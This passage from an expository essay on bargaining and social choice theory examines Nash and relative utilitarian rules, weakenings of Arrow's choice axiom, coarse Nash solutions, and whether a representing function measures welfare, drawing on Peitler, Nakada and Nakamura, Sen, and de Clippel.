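No efficient and anonymous rule has all three properties, because only the Nash rule has the first two, and it lacks the third. Someone who believes utilities are comparable can give up scale invariance and keep a fixed welfare function. Someone who thinks the units are arbitrary has to choose between Arrow's axiom and expected utility.

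The two axioms about lotteries are weaker than the full expected-utility requirement. Peitler shows this by dropping symmetry and giving two rules that satisfy the remaining axioms but violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. One breaks relative utilitarian ties in favour of person 1. The other has straight indifference lines that are not parallel, so the trade-off between the two people depends on how well off they are. Peitler then adds continuity and independence, which exclude both rules and leave only weighted versions of relative utilitarianism.

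### Diamond's coin flip

Suppose two people want the same indivisible item. In 1967 Peter Diamond argued that a fair society should prefer tossing a coin to giving the item to either of them, since the toss gives both a chance. This preference conflicts with expected utility because it ranks a lottery above both of its outcomes. Diamond took this as a reason to reject the expected utility axioms as a standard for social choice.

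Peitler answers that the toss may appeal to us for reasons the model is supposed to leave out. People may care about how the decision is made, and feel better about losing a public toss than losing by decree. In that case, the public toss gives them more utility than the same lottery carried out in secret, and a rational arbitrator can prefer it. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and under relative utilitarianism, both allocations and every lottery between them are acceptable. Finally, a toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but the theory assumes an unbiased arbitrator.

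To set these reasons aside, Peitler imagines a secret lottery that destroys the item with probability k and otherwise gives each person an equal chance of getting it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules rank this lottery above giving the item to either person whenever k is less than 1, even if the item will almost certainly be destroyed. Relative utilitarianism ranks the lottery lower whenever k is greater than 0.

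This is a strong objection to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but Diamond could accept a small risk k of destroying the item without accepting every risk below 1. Some rules in Nakamura's family do this. Giving the item to one person has a value of 1 − c, where c is the weight on the smaller fraction, and the lottery has a value of (1 − k)/2, so the rule chooses the lottery when k is less than 2c − 1. If c is 0.6, for example, it chooses the lottery when the risk is below 20%. Such a rule violates expected utility, but it doesn't put equal chances above everything else.

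Peitler also finds support in the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators rule clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But parties to a legal dispute rarely have equally good claims, so these cases are weak evidence about what an arbitrator should do when the claims are equally good.

### What keeps the claim testable?

If W can vary with the feasible set X in any way, every choice rule maximises some W, because for each X we can let W be 1 at the selected vectors and 0 elsewhere. If we also require W to be continuous and strongly monotone on each set, we can test only whether the rule is efficient. By the theorem for finitely many feasible sets, applied to one set at a time, such a W exists whenever the selected vectors form a closed set and are strongly Pareto optimal.

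Peitler's standard is more demanding even for a single set. A group cannot select (5, 3) from cmp{(10, 1), (5, 3), (4, 4)}, because a lottery between the other two corners would give (5, 3.5), and one of those corners must be at least as good as the lottery. But without an axiom such as weak IIA, the group can still favour person 1 in one set and person 2 in the next.

Nakamura's representation connects choices from different sets. To test it, we divide each recorded set and choice by that set's maxima and look for a single W that fits all the results. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choices from the two triangles pass this test on the inclusive reading, since (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 2/3) each maximise the minimum coordinate in their rescaled set.

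The mediator from the opening example does not pass, at least if W has to be symmetric. After (10, 1) became unavailable, she chose (4, 4) over (6, 3). The most each person could then get was 6 and 4 respectively, so as fractions of these maxima the two options are (0.67, 1) and (1, 0.75). Swapping the two people in the first gives (1, 0.67), which is no better for anyone than (1, 0.75). A continuous, weakly monotone and symmetric W must therefore rank (6, 3) at least as high as (4, 4), so (4, 4) cannot be the only choice. She changed her mind because person 1 had lost a large prize. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also shifts towards person 2 after that loss, from (6, 2.4) to (4.5, 3), but it wastes utility both times.

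Even a testable rule of this kind can lose the main advantage of a fixed welfare function, which is that its choices don't cycle. The three vectors from the voting example, a = (3, 1, 2), b = (2, 3, 1) and c = (1, 2, 3), show this. In cmp{a, b}, the maxima are 3, 3 and 2, so the fractions add up to about 2.33 at a and 2.17 at b, and relative utilitarianism selects a. By the same calculation, it selects b from cmp{b, c} and c from cmp{a, c}, so the group is as easy to exploit as Mr Jones was with his properties.

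Peitler and Schlag (2024) consider how to choose the reference set in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. One of their rules scales each person's utility so that the worst feasible option is 0 and the best is 1. The other uses every option that is possible in the general setting as the reference set, even if it is not feasible now.

In their example, a firm with no production costs sells to students and adults. It can charge students \$20 and adults \$35, or a regulator can require a single price, which would be \$30. Consumer surplus, what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay, is as follows.

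| Policy | Students | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | \$10,000 | \$61,250 | \$71,250 |
| Single price | \$2,500 | \$80,000 | \$82,500 |

Total surplus favours the single price. If we measure each group's surplus against what it would be if the product were free, the single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' score from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices are better on this measure. If we use only the two feasible policies as the reference set, everyone scores 1 under the policy they prefer and 0 under the other, so the rule counts how many people prefer each policy and the result is a tie.

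A planner who could pick the reference set after seeing these results could justify any of the three answers. Peitler and Schlag warn that planners who may tailor the context to each application can justify almost any choice, and they recommend keeping to their two rules. They favour the feasible set for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together, and the wider setting for public policy, where governments often decide on proposals one at a time.

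Using the wider setting removes the cycle in the example with three vectors. If a, b and c are all possible in the setting, each person's scale stays the same when one of the vectors becomes unavailable, so the three always tie. But W is then a fixed function within that setting, so the rule satisfies Arrow's axiom there and no longer responds when someone loses an opportunity.

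## What if some outcomes cannot be ranked?

The last section's objections to Arrow's choice axiom concerned its Chernoff half, which requires a rule to keep a compromise when the feasible set shrinks. Nakada and Nakamura argue that the dual half is open to criticism too. When the set grows, this half requires a rule that accepted two vectors to keep both or drop both. This makes sense if the two are equally good. But a group may accept both because it can't say which is better, and a new option may then be better than only one of them.

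Suppose the members of a group agree that welfare is a weighted product of utilities but disagree about the weights. Some use (0.6, 0.4) and others (0.4, 0.6). A utility vector y beats x if both products are higher at y. The group accepts every vector that no feasible vector beats.

| Option | Weights (0.6, 0.4) | Weights (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (12, 1.8) | 5.62 | 3.84 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

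The group accepts both corners of cmp{(4, 4), (12, 1.8)}. If (5, 5) becomes feasible, the group accepts (12, 1.8) and (5, 5) but drops (4, 4), which is worse for both people than (5, 5). This violates the dual half of Arrow's axiom, so no welfare function fits the choices exactly. Nakada and Nakamura describe a case with the same structure, in which one outcome is equal but modest, another is unequal with a high total, and a third improves on the first for everyone. Dropping only the first seems reasonable.

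### Two weaker axioms

Nakada and Nakamura keep the Chernoff axiom and replace its dual with two weaker conditions.

- Weak dual Chernoff axiom: F(X) ∩ F(Y) ⊆ F(X ∪ Y). If the rule selects a vector from each of two sets, it also selects it from their union.
- Independence of irrelevant expansions (IIE): if Y ⊆ X and F(X) ⊆ Y, then F(Y) ⊆ F(X). If the set grows and the rule selects none of the new vectors, it keeps everything it selected before.

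The Chernoff axiom and its weak dual together are equivalent to the weak Arrow axiom,

F(X) ∩ F(Y) = F(X ∪ Y) ∩ X ∩ Y.

Both conditions allow the group to drop (4, 4). The weak dual doesn't require the group to keep (4, 4), because the group rejects it from cmp{(4, 4), (5, 5)}. IIE doesn't apply, because the group accepts the new vector (5, 5).

The weak dual does exclude a different way of combining the two products, which is to accept any outcome that maximises at least one of them. A group that follows this rule accepts (4, 4) when the only alternative is either (12, 1.8) or (1.8, 12). If both alternatives are feasible, each maximises one product, so the group rejects (4, 4) even though neither alternative beats it.

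Lotteries remove this difference. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) studies preferences in which one lottery beats another if every utility function in a compact set ranks it higher. On a convex set, the unbeaten lotteries are exactly those that maximise some average of the functions. The same argument works here, because weighted products are linear in logarithms and a convex, comprehensive set of positive vectors stays convex when we take logarithms. So on convex sets, the unbeaten vectors are those that maximise a product with some weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on person 1. In the example, a coin toss between the outer corners gives (6.9, 6.9), which beats (4, 4).

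IIE excludes some choice rules that satisfy the weak Arrow axiom. One example is the rule of a group for which y beats x if y has a higher total and nobody loses a full unit in moving from x to y. From cmp{(4, 4), (8, 2.4)} the group accepts both corners, since person 2 would lose 1.6 units in moving to (8, 2.4). If (6, 3.2) is added, it beats (4, 4) but loses to (8, 2.4), so the group accepts only (8, 2.4). This violates IIE because the new vector eliminates (4, 4) without being acceptable itself.

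### Choosing what nothing beats

A relation is quasi-transitive if its strict part is transitive, so that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. The group that limits losses to one unit violates this condition. The group with two weighted products satisfies it, even though being unranked is not transitive. For that group, (4, 4) is unranked against (12, 1.8), and (12, 1.8) against (5, 5), but (5, 5) beats (4, 4). The coffee drinker's preferences are also quasi-transitive.

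For rules defined on all finite sets of options, each set of consistency conditions corresponds to a type of relation. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) attributes these results as follows.

| Conditions on choices | The rule selects what nothing beats under a complete relation that is | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff and weak dual Chernoff | acyclic | Sen (1971) |
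| Chernoff, weak dual Chernoff and IIE | quasi-transitive | Schwartz (1976) |
| Chernoff and dual Chernoff | transitive | Bordes (1976) |

Acyclic here means that strict preferences never form a cycle. Nakada and Nakamura credit the quasi-transitive result to a 2008 paper by Christopher Tyson. The working paper on which that paper is based, *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson 2005), includes the result in a review of classical theory and compares it with a theorem of Sen's.

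Nakada and Nakamura extend the result to utility vectors. Suppose a rule satisfies efficiency, closed-graph continuity, the weak Arrow axiom and IIE. Then there is a quasi-transitive, weakly monotone and continuous relation such that

F(X) = {x in X : no y in X beats x}.

Continuity here means that if y beats x, then vectors close enough to y beat vectors close enough to x.

In the proof, x beats y if the rule rejects y from cmp{x, y}. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. By the Chernoff axiom, the rule can't select y or z from cmp{x, y, z}. By efficiency, it can't select anything below y, since it would then have to select y too. Everything it selects therefore lies in cmp{x, z}. If it selected z from cmp{x, z}, IIE would require it to select z from cmp{x, y, z}, which it can't. So it rejects z from cmp{x, z}, and x beats z.

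The relation also fits choices from larger sets. If y beats x and both are in X, the Chernoff axiom prevents the rule from selecting x. If nothing in X beats x, the rule selects x from cmp{x, y} for every y in X. By the weak dual Chernoff axiom, the rule then selects x from the hull of x and any finite number of vectors in X. Such hulls can come as close to X as we like, so by continuity the rule selects x from X.

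Nakada and Nakamura also state the converse, but it needs a further property. If each vector in a convergent sequence beats the one before it, the limit must beat the first vector. Suppose, for example, that a vector's score is its total, plus a bonus of 10 if person 2 gets more than 2, and the group is unsure whether exactly 2 is enough for the bonus. One vector beats another if its lowest possible score exceeds the other's highest. On the line from (4, 3) to (6, 2), each vector before (6, 2) beats all earlier ones, but (6, 2) beats none of them because its score may be only 8. The group selects only (6, 2) from the hull of the whole line, but it also selects (5, 2.5) from cmp{(5, 2.5), (6, 2)}, which violates IIE. The four axioms imply the property about limits, so adding it to the conditions on the relation restores the equivalence.

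### Unranked or equally good?

When a rule selects two vectors, they may be equally good or unranked. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can sometimes reveal which. One test is to improve one vector slightly. If (4, 4) and (12, 1.8) were equally good, (4.1, 4.1) would be better than (12, 1.8). But the group with two products still accepts both from cmp{(4.1, 4.1), (12, 1.8)}, so (4, 4) and (12, 1.8) were not equally good.

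This matters if the group faces a series of exchanges. In Bossert and Suzumura's account of the money pump, an agent is willing to trade what it has for anything at least as good. If the group treated unranked vectors as equally good, it would be willing to exchange (5, 5) for (12, 1.8), and then (12, 1.8) for (4, 4), which would leave both people worse off than at the start. Quasi-transitivity rules out cycles of strict improvements, but not this sequence. The group could refuse the second exchange because it remembers giving up (5, 5), but its choice would then depend on more than what is currently feasible.

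### Coarse Nash solutions

Now add scale invariance, and suppose all utilities are positive. As in the derivation of the weighted Nash product, whether y beats x depends only on log y − log x. Let A be the set of these differences for which y beats x. Nakada and Nakamura call A an improving set if it is open and satisfies two conditions:

- it contains every vector whose entries are all positive, and no vector whose entries are all zero or negative;
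- if z and z′ are in A, so is z + z′.

The first condition corresponds to monotonicity. The second corresponds to quasi-transitivity, because it means that two improvements in a row are also an improvement. A coarse Nash solution selects x from X if no y in X has log y − log x in A. Nakada and Nakamura's main theorem is that coarse Nash solutions are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, closed-graph continuity, scale invariance, the weak Arrow axiom and IIE. The property about limits holds automatically here, because A is open and contains the sum of any two of its members.

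The size of A determines how decisive the rule is. For two people, we can measure decisiveness by halving one person's utility and finding how much the other must gain for the change to be an improvement.

| y beats x if | If one person's utility halves, the other's must grow by a factor of more than | Corners selected from cmp{(10, 1), (6, 3), (4, 4)} |
|---|---|---|
| the product is higher | 2 | (6, 3) |
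| the product is more than 20% higher, or everyone gains | 2.4 | (6, 3), (4, 4) |
| both weighted products are higher | 2.83 | (6, 3), (4, 4) |
| everyone gains | no factor is enough | all three |

At one extreme, A is a half-space {z : w₁z₁ + ... + wₙzₙ > 0} and the rule is a weighted Nash rule. At the other, A contains only vectors with all entries positive, and the rule selects every weakly Pareto optimal vector. No efficient rule is less decisive, since any efficient rule selects only weakly Pareto optimal vectors. In the opening example, this rule selects (6, 1), although (6, 3) gives person 2 three times as much without giving person 1 less. A group that requires unanimity between the two weighted products rejects (6, 1), because both weights are positive in each product and so both products rank (6, 3) higher.

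The rule with the 20% threshold is also slightly wasteful, since it selects (6, 2.6) along with (6, 3), where the product is only about 15% higher. Nakada and Nakamura describe the threshold as a difference between products, but it limits their ratio, because A contains differences of logarithms. A fixed difference would depend on the units of utility and violate scale invariance.

Every coarse Nash solution includes the choices of some weighted Nash rule. The proof is short when A is symmetric and there are two people. If (z₁, z₂) is in A, so is (z₂, z₁), and so is their sum, (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂). Since A contains no vector whose entries are all zero or negative, z₁ + z₂ must be positive. Every improvement therefore raises the ordinary Nash product, so nothing beats a vector that maximises it.

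In general, we need to find weights for which A lies inside the half-space w₁z₁ + ... + wₙzₙ > 0. If there were none, some average of members of A, with rational weights, would have no positive entry. Multiplying it by a common denominator would give a sum of members of A, which must itself be in A, but A contains no such vector. (If someone's weight is zero, the weighted product, like the sum, may have no maximiser on some sets in Nakada and Nakamura's domain.)

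### One welfare function or several?

On the inclusive reading of maximising a function, every vector the rule accepts is a maximiser. Coarse Nash solutions reverse this by accepting every maximiser of the weighted product, and possibly other vectors too. A planner who needs one answer can therefore maximise the product and get a vector the rule accepts.

Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, study such functions for general relations. A Richter–Peleg representation gives y a higher value than x whenever y is strictly preferred, and the same value whenever the two are equally good. Its maximisers are always unbeaten, but equal values don't show whether two options are equally good or unranked. For any one feasible set, we can choose such a function so that its maximisers are exactly the unbeaten vectors, but the function may have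 to change with the set. In the example with two products, it must give (4, 4) and (12, 1.8) the same value when only those two corners are available, but must give (4, 4) a lower value than (12, 1.8) once (5, 5) is feasible.

Several fixed welfare functions together can describe a choice rule that no single one can. We can describe a coarse Nash solution by unanimity among weighted products exactly when A is convex. A is then an open convex cone, and so an intersection of half-spaces, each corresponding to one set of weights. For two people, the rule that selects all weakly Pareto optimal vectors uses the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its welfare functions are the two people's own utilities.

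The set A for the 20% threshold isn't convex. Multiplying person 1's utility by 4 and halving person 2's doubles the product, so this change counts as an improvement. If we split it into ten equal proportional steps, each step raises the product by about 7% and makes person 2 worse off, so no step counts as an improvement. A weighted product that rises over the whole change must rise at each step, so unanimity among weighted products can't generate this rule.

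Unanimity among continuous welfare functions can describe every coarse Nash solution. For each positive vector a, let Wₐ(y) be the largest λ such that y beats every vector ta with 0 < t < λ. If a = (1, ..., 1) and the ordering is complete, this is the equal-vector number from the central theorem. For any improving set A, Wₐ is continuous and weakly monotone, and it is higher at y than at x whenever y beats x. If y doesn't beat x, Wₓ is not higher at y than at x, because Wₓ(x) = 1 and Wₓ(y) ≤ 1. So y beats x exactly when every Wₐ is higher at y than at x.

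Without scale invariance, even an infinite family of continuous functions may not be enough. Suppose y beats x if everyone gains, or if the total rises by more than a threshold. The threshold is 0 if person 2 gets less than 2 in x, and 5 otherwise. The rule that selects unbeaten vectors satisfies efficiency, closed-graph continuity, the weak Arrow axiom and IIE.

(9, 1) beats (6, 2 − 1/k) for every k because it has a larger total, so any continuous W in the family must satisfy W(9, 1) ≥ W(6, 2). By monotonicity, W(9.1, 1.1) > W(6, 2) for every W in the family. But the rule accepts both (9.1, 1.1) and (6, 2), because moving from (6, 2) to (9.1, 1.1) raises the total by only 2.2 and person 2 would lose the protected level of utility. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) gives another ordering that no family of continuous functions can represent, again because continuity forces all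 the functions to rank two outcomes the same way when the ordering leaves them unranked.

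## Does the representing function measure welfare?

Suppose a choice rule raises none of these difficulties, and a continuous, weakly monotone W fits it exactly. It is tempting to conclude that W is the group's welfare. But someone who says that a rule maximises welfare may mean any of three things:

- the rule selects the outcomes that somebody maximising W would select;
- the group, or its planner, aims to make W as large as possible;
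- W measures how good the outcomes are.

The theorems prove only the as-if claim. The claims about aims and measurement need evidence or arguments from outside the choices.

### A product that nobody calculates

A group can maximise a function without anyone aiming to do so. In a procedure dating back to Frederik Zeuthen's work of 1930, two people each propose an outcome and calculate what share of their utility they would lose by accepting the other's proposal. Whoever would lose the smaller share makes the next concession.

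In the opening example, suppose person 1 proposes (10, 1) and person 2 proposes (4, 4). Person 1 would lose 60% by giving in and person 2 would lose 75%, so person 1 concedes and proposes (6, 3). Now person 1 would lose a third and person 2 only a quarter, so person 2 accepts. They have arrived at the outcome with the highest product. In general, if person 1 proposes x and person 2 proposes y, person 1 concedes when

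(x₁ − y₁)/x₁ < (y₂ − x₂)/y₂,

which simplifies to x₁x₂ < y₁y₂. The person whose proposal has the lower product always gives way, although each of them thinks only about their own losses.

Even a function that somebody does pursue may be a poor measure of welfare. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which describe a person's choices, from mental preferences, which reflect the person's well-being. In their most extreme example, someone has a clear notion of what makes them happy but behaves as if minimising their happiness, perhaps because of a mistaken rule of thumb. The ordering that rationalises this person's choices is the reverse of the one that reflects their well-being.

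Under weak monotonicity, W rises whenever everyone's utility rises. This guarantees that W rises whenever everyone becomes better off only if the utility numbers measure well-being. If we infer the numbers from the choices of people who choose badly, W may rise even when everyone becomes worse off.

Individual choices may also fail to reveal which outcomes are better for everyone. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each choose a or b. Both players prefer both choosing a to both choosing b, and prefer either of these to choosing differently. Neither player alone can change the outcome from both choosing b to both choosing a, so neither ever faces a choice between those two outcomes. To apply even weak Pareto optimality here, we need information about the players' preferences that their choices in the game do not reveal.

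Samuelson kept the theory of choice separate from welfare economics. Bossert and Suzumura quote the end of his 1938 article, where he says that nothing in it touches on welfare economics, except by showing that the traditional theory had confused the two subjects. Ian Little, by contrast, suggested in 1949 that people are on the whole likely to be happier the more they can have what they would choose. That is plausible for many choices, but it is an additional claim about people that no consistency axiom implies.

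### What differences in W mean

Since W is unique only up to an increasing transformation, the size of a difference in W has no meaning without further assumptions. The product is 10 at (10, 1), 16 at (4, 4) and 18 at (6, 3), so moving from (10, 1) to (4, 4) seems to raise welfare three times as much as moving from (4, 4) to (6, 3). The first gain is about four times the second if we use the logarithm of the product, and slightly smaller than the second if we use the sixth power, although all three functions lead to the same choices.

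The equal-vector number has a more definite unit. Under the product rule, it is 4 at (4, 4) and about 4.24 at (6, 3), so (6, 3) is as good as giving both people about 4.24. But we can call this improvement of 0.24 half as large as one of 0.48 only if we assume that an extra unit for everyone is equally valuable at every level.

Lotteries can give differences in W a meaning if the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of W. The Nash rule does not rank lotteries by the expected value of the Nash product because, as we saw, it can rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes. Adding lotteries therefore does not make the Nash product a scale of social value.

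### Comparisons between people

W also ranks outcomes in which one person gains and another loses. To see which axioms presuppose that we can compare the two people's utilities, we can replace person 1's utilities with their squares, leave person 2's alone, and change the rule's choices to match. The utilitarian rule then becomes the rule that maximises √x₁ + x₂. If every change of this kind preserves an axiom, that axiom doesn't require comparisons between people.

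| Axiom | What it needs to compare |
|---|---|
| Efficiency, Arrow's axiom, closed-graph continuity | only each person's own levels of utility |
| Compromise condition | also the sizes of each person's own gains and losses |
| Scale invariance | ratios of each person's own utilities |
| Anonymity, Hammond equity | different people's levels of utility |
| Pigou–Dalton principle | different people's levels, gains and losses |

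The axioms of the central theorem do not require interpersonal comparisons. The equal-vector construction does not require them either, although it uses vectors such as (4, 4), because these serve only as a scale. We could use the vectors (t, 2t) instead and get a different function that represents the same ordering.

Anonymity does not require interpersonal comparisons of utility when the rule is scale-invariant. If such a rule is anonymous when we measure person 1's utility in one unit, it is anonymous in every other unit too. The Nash rule can therefore treat people symmetrically without a common scale.

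Scale invariance still uses ratios of each person's utilities. A stronger condition discards these too, by requiring that no increasing transformation of either person's utilities affects the choice. If one positive vector is better for person 1 and another is better for person 2, we can turn that pair into any other such pair by transforming each person's utilities separately, so W must resolve every conflict in the same way. It cannot always declare a tie, because (2, 1) and (3, 1.5) would then both be as good as (1, 2), although (3, 1.5) is better for both people than (2, 1). One person must therefore win every conflict, and by continuity W ignores the other person's utilities.

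This fits a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley, which de Clippel (2009) cites in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*. For two bargainers, no solution defined on utility sets can at once be efficient, make both better off than disagreement, and depend only on how each person ranks outcomes.

A function that trades off one person's utility against another's need not be based on a judgement about who benefits more. In a weighted product, person 1 may have twice the weight of person 2 because person 1 represents twice as many people or owns twice as many shares. To interpret the function as a measure of welfare, we would need a reason to think that the weights reflect how much each person's utility contributes to the good.

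### The largest slice of cake

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something external to them, such as objectives, values or norms.

Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, develops one of Sen's examples into a rule for a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when we add a large one. This switch violates the Chernoff axiom, and each larger slice we add causes another violation. But the choices are coherent once we know that the guest likes cake and thinks it rude to take the largest slice.

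The person who minimises their own happiness is the opposite case, since their choices satisfy every consistency axiom but defeat their purpose. We therefore need to know a person's aim before we can excuse a violation of the axioms or be reassured that there is none.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, find the same pattern in Luce and Raiffa's objection to Nash's IIA. In that objection, an arbitrator considers each party's disappointment, which is how far they fall short of the most they could have got, and so changes the settlement when one party's best outcomes become unavailable.

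### Can the theory include norms?

Bossert and Suzumura (2008) reply in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* that the theory of rational choice can accommodate Sen's examples. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each with a feasible set and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. The remaining options in the set are admissible. Given the norm, an ordering rationalises a choice rule if the rule always selects exactly the top-ranked admissible options.

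The norm forbids the guest from taking the largest slice in each set, and the ordering ranks larger slices higher. When the set contains only the small and medium slices, only the small one is admissible. Adding the large slice makes the medium one admissible too, and the guest takes it because it ranks above the small one.

Bossert and Suzumura adapt Richter's theorem to this setting. In their version, x is directly revealed preferred to y if the rule selects x from a set in which y is admissible. An ordering rationalises the choices, given the norm, if and only if the rule selects every admissible option that is revealed preferred, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, to all the admissible options in the set. If the norm forbids nothing, this is Richter's original result.

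However, we have to identify the norm independently of the choices. Otherwise we could explain any rule by saying that all options are equally good and a norm forbids everything the rule rejects.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues raise two more objections. Norms are rarely absolute. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango even if they think it rude. The arbitrator's concern about disappointment does not fit the model either, since it counts against some settlements without forbidding any.

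They propose redescribing the options instead. Choosing x from one set and choosing x from another count as the same option only if they are alike in the respects that matter to the chooser. If we made the whole feasible set part of every option's description, no two sets would share an option, and no choices could violate the axioms. The description should therefore include only what is relevant. Baccelli describes each of the guest's slices by its rank in size, and the guest then always takes the second-largest slice, as the Chernoff axiom requires.

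For the arbitrator, the relevant features of an option are how far it leaves each person below their maximum. So x counts as the same option in two sets only if everyone's maximum is the same in both, and Arrow's axiom applies only when the maxima stay fixed. This restricted axiom is Peitler's weak IIA. It is therefore Arrow's axiom for someone who cares about shortfalls, though it looked like a compromise between Arrow's axiom and its critics.

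Bossert and Suzumura describe their result as a peaceful coexistence between Sen's criticism and the theory of rational choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree. They object that we can choose the right norm or the right description only if we already know what the chooser cares about, which was Sen's point, and they apply this objection to their own model too. When choices violate an axiom, either the chooser is incoherent or we have described the options wrongly, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone. According to Baccelli, the examples show that finding the right description requires knowledge of people's preferences, but not that coherent people ever violate the Chernoff axiom under that description.

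I think Bhattacharyya and colleagues are right about what the formal results can settle. Bossert and Suzumura's theorem is still useful because it lets us test whether a particular norm explains the choices.

### Five problems with the same utility set

If the description of the options reflects what the chooser cares about, describing outcomes by utility vectors assumes that a group cares only about utilities, an assumption called welfarism. A rule defined on utility sets has to treat two cases alike if their utility sets are the same. It can't depend on whether two people found the bread they are dividing or one of them baked it, or on whether two units of utility come from medicine that someone needs or from a concert ticket.

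According to de Clippel, John Roemer first emphasised that axiomatic bargaining theory depends on such an assumption. De Clippel illustrates it with five problems in which two people can use lotteries and get nothing if they disagree. In each problem, the feasible utility vectors are those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. The last column of this table gives one way to reach (2, 2), the utilities that the Nash rule selects.

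| What they can share | Utility of person 1 | Utility of person 2 | An outcome worth (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$4 | money | money | \$2 each |
| up to \$16 for person 1 or \$4 for person 2 | a quarter of the money | money | a coin toss between \$16 for person 1 and \$4 for person 2 |
| \$4 | a quarter of the money squared | a concave function of money | a coin toss for the whole \$4 |
| as in the second problem | square root of the money | money | \$4 for person 1 and \$2 for person 2 |
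| four apples and four bananas | half the number of fruits | square root of apples times bananas | two apples and two bananas each |

Only the first problem is clearly symmetric in economic terms. Equal division is an obvious solution there, but it is much less obvious why the same utilities should determine the solution to the other four. De Clippel says that this needs an argument, not that it is necessarily wrong.

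The objection also has a history in welfare economics. In 1959 John Hicks gave up what he called "Economic Welfarism", which concerned the step from utility to the general good. As Bossert and Suzumura recount, Hicks had come to believe that an economist who makes a recommendation "is responsible for it in the round", including its non-economic aspects.

One reply is to define the rule on economic problems rather than utility sets, and to state welfarism explicitly as an axiom, which requires the rule to select outcomes with the same utilities whenever two problems have the same utility set. De Clippel finds this axiom unappealing because its implications for actual goods and preferences are hard to see. He replaces it with a weaker condition, that the choice must not depend on how people rank infeasible outcomes. The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies this condition and economic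 versions of Nash's axioms, so welfarism follows without being assumed. A similar result holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule only if bargaining may involve more than one good.

The weaker condition is still a substantial restriction. Suppose the only possibilities are that person 1 gets a house, person 2 gets a car, or neither gets anything. Each person wants the highest possible chance of their own prize, so their fear of risk doesn't affect how they rank the feasible lotteries. The rule must therefore give them the same chances whether or not one of them is desperate to avoid leaving with nothing.

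Another of de Clippel's axioms requires the rule to select any feasible lottery that both people find exactly as good as one it already selects. He considers this convincing if the two people care only about satisfying their preferences. Someone who thinks the baker has a right to the bread will reject the axiom whenever one of two equally satisfying outcomes violates that right. Stating the axioms separately shows which assumption this critic has to deny, though it doesn't answer the objection about rights.

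### Arguing about trade-offs

A welfare function can be useful even if nobody aims to maximise it and it measures nothing. Suppose a committee cannot agree whether to use the utilitarian rule, the Nash rule or maximin. Each side can call its rule fair, which may not settle the argument. But since each rule maximises a welfare function W, the committee can compare the rules by asking how much person 1 can lose, when person 2 gains one unit, before W falls.

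| Rule | Starting from (6, 3) | Starting from (60, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 |
| Nash | 1.5 | 15 |
| Maximin | 3 | 57 |

Every function that represents the rule's ordering implies the same trade-offs, though if the rule covers only convex sets, its choices may leave some of them undetermined. A committee member who liked maximin because it protects the worst-off now has to decide whether one unit for person 2 is worth 57 units to person 1.

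A supporter of the Nash rule may reply that the figure of 15 is misleading because the two people's units are not comparable. In both cases person 1 loses a quarter of their utility and person 2 gains a third. The committee can then discuss whether its utility numbers have a common scale, which is easier to answer than whether the Nash rule is fair.

No such table exists for the mediator in the opening example. Whether she would take two units from person 1 to give one to person 2 depends on whether (10, 1) is feasible, so the committee would have to judge her decisions separately for each feasible set.
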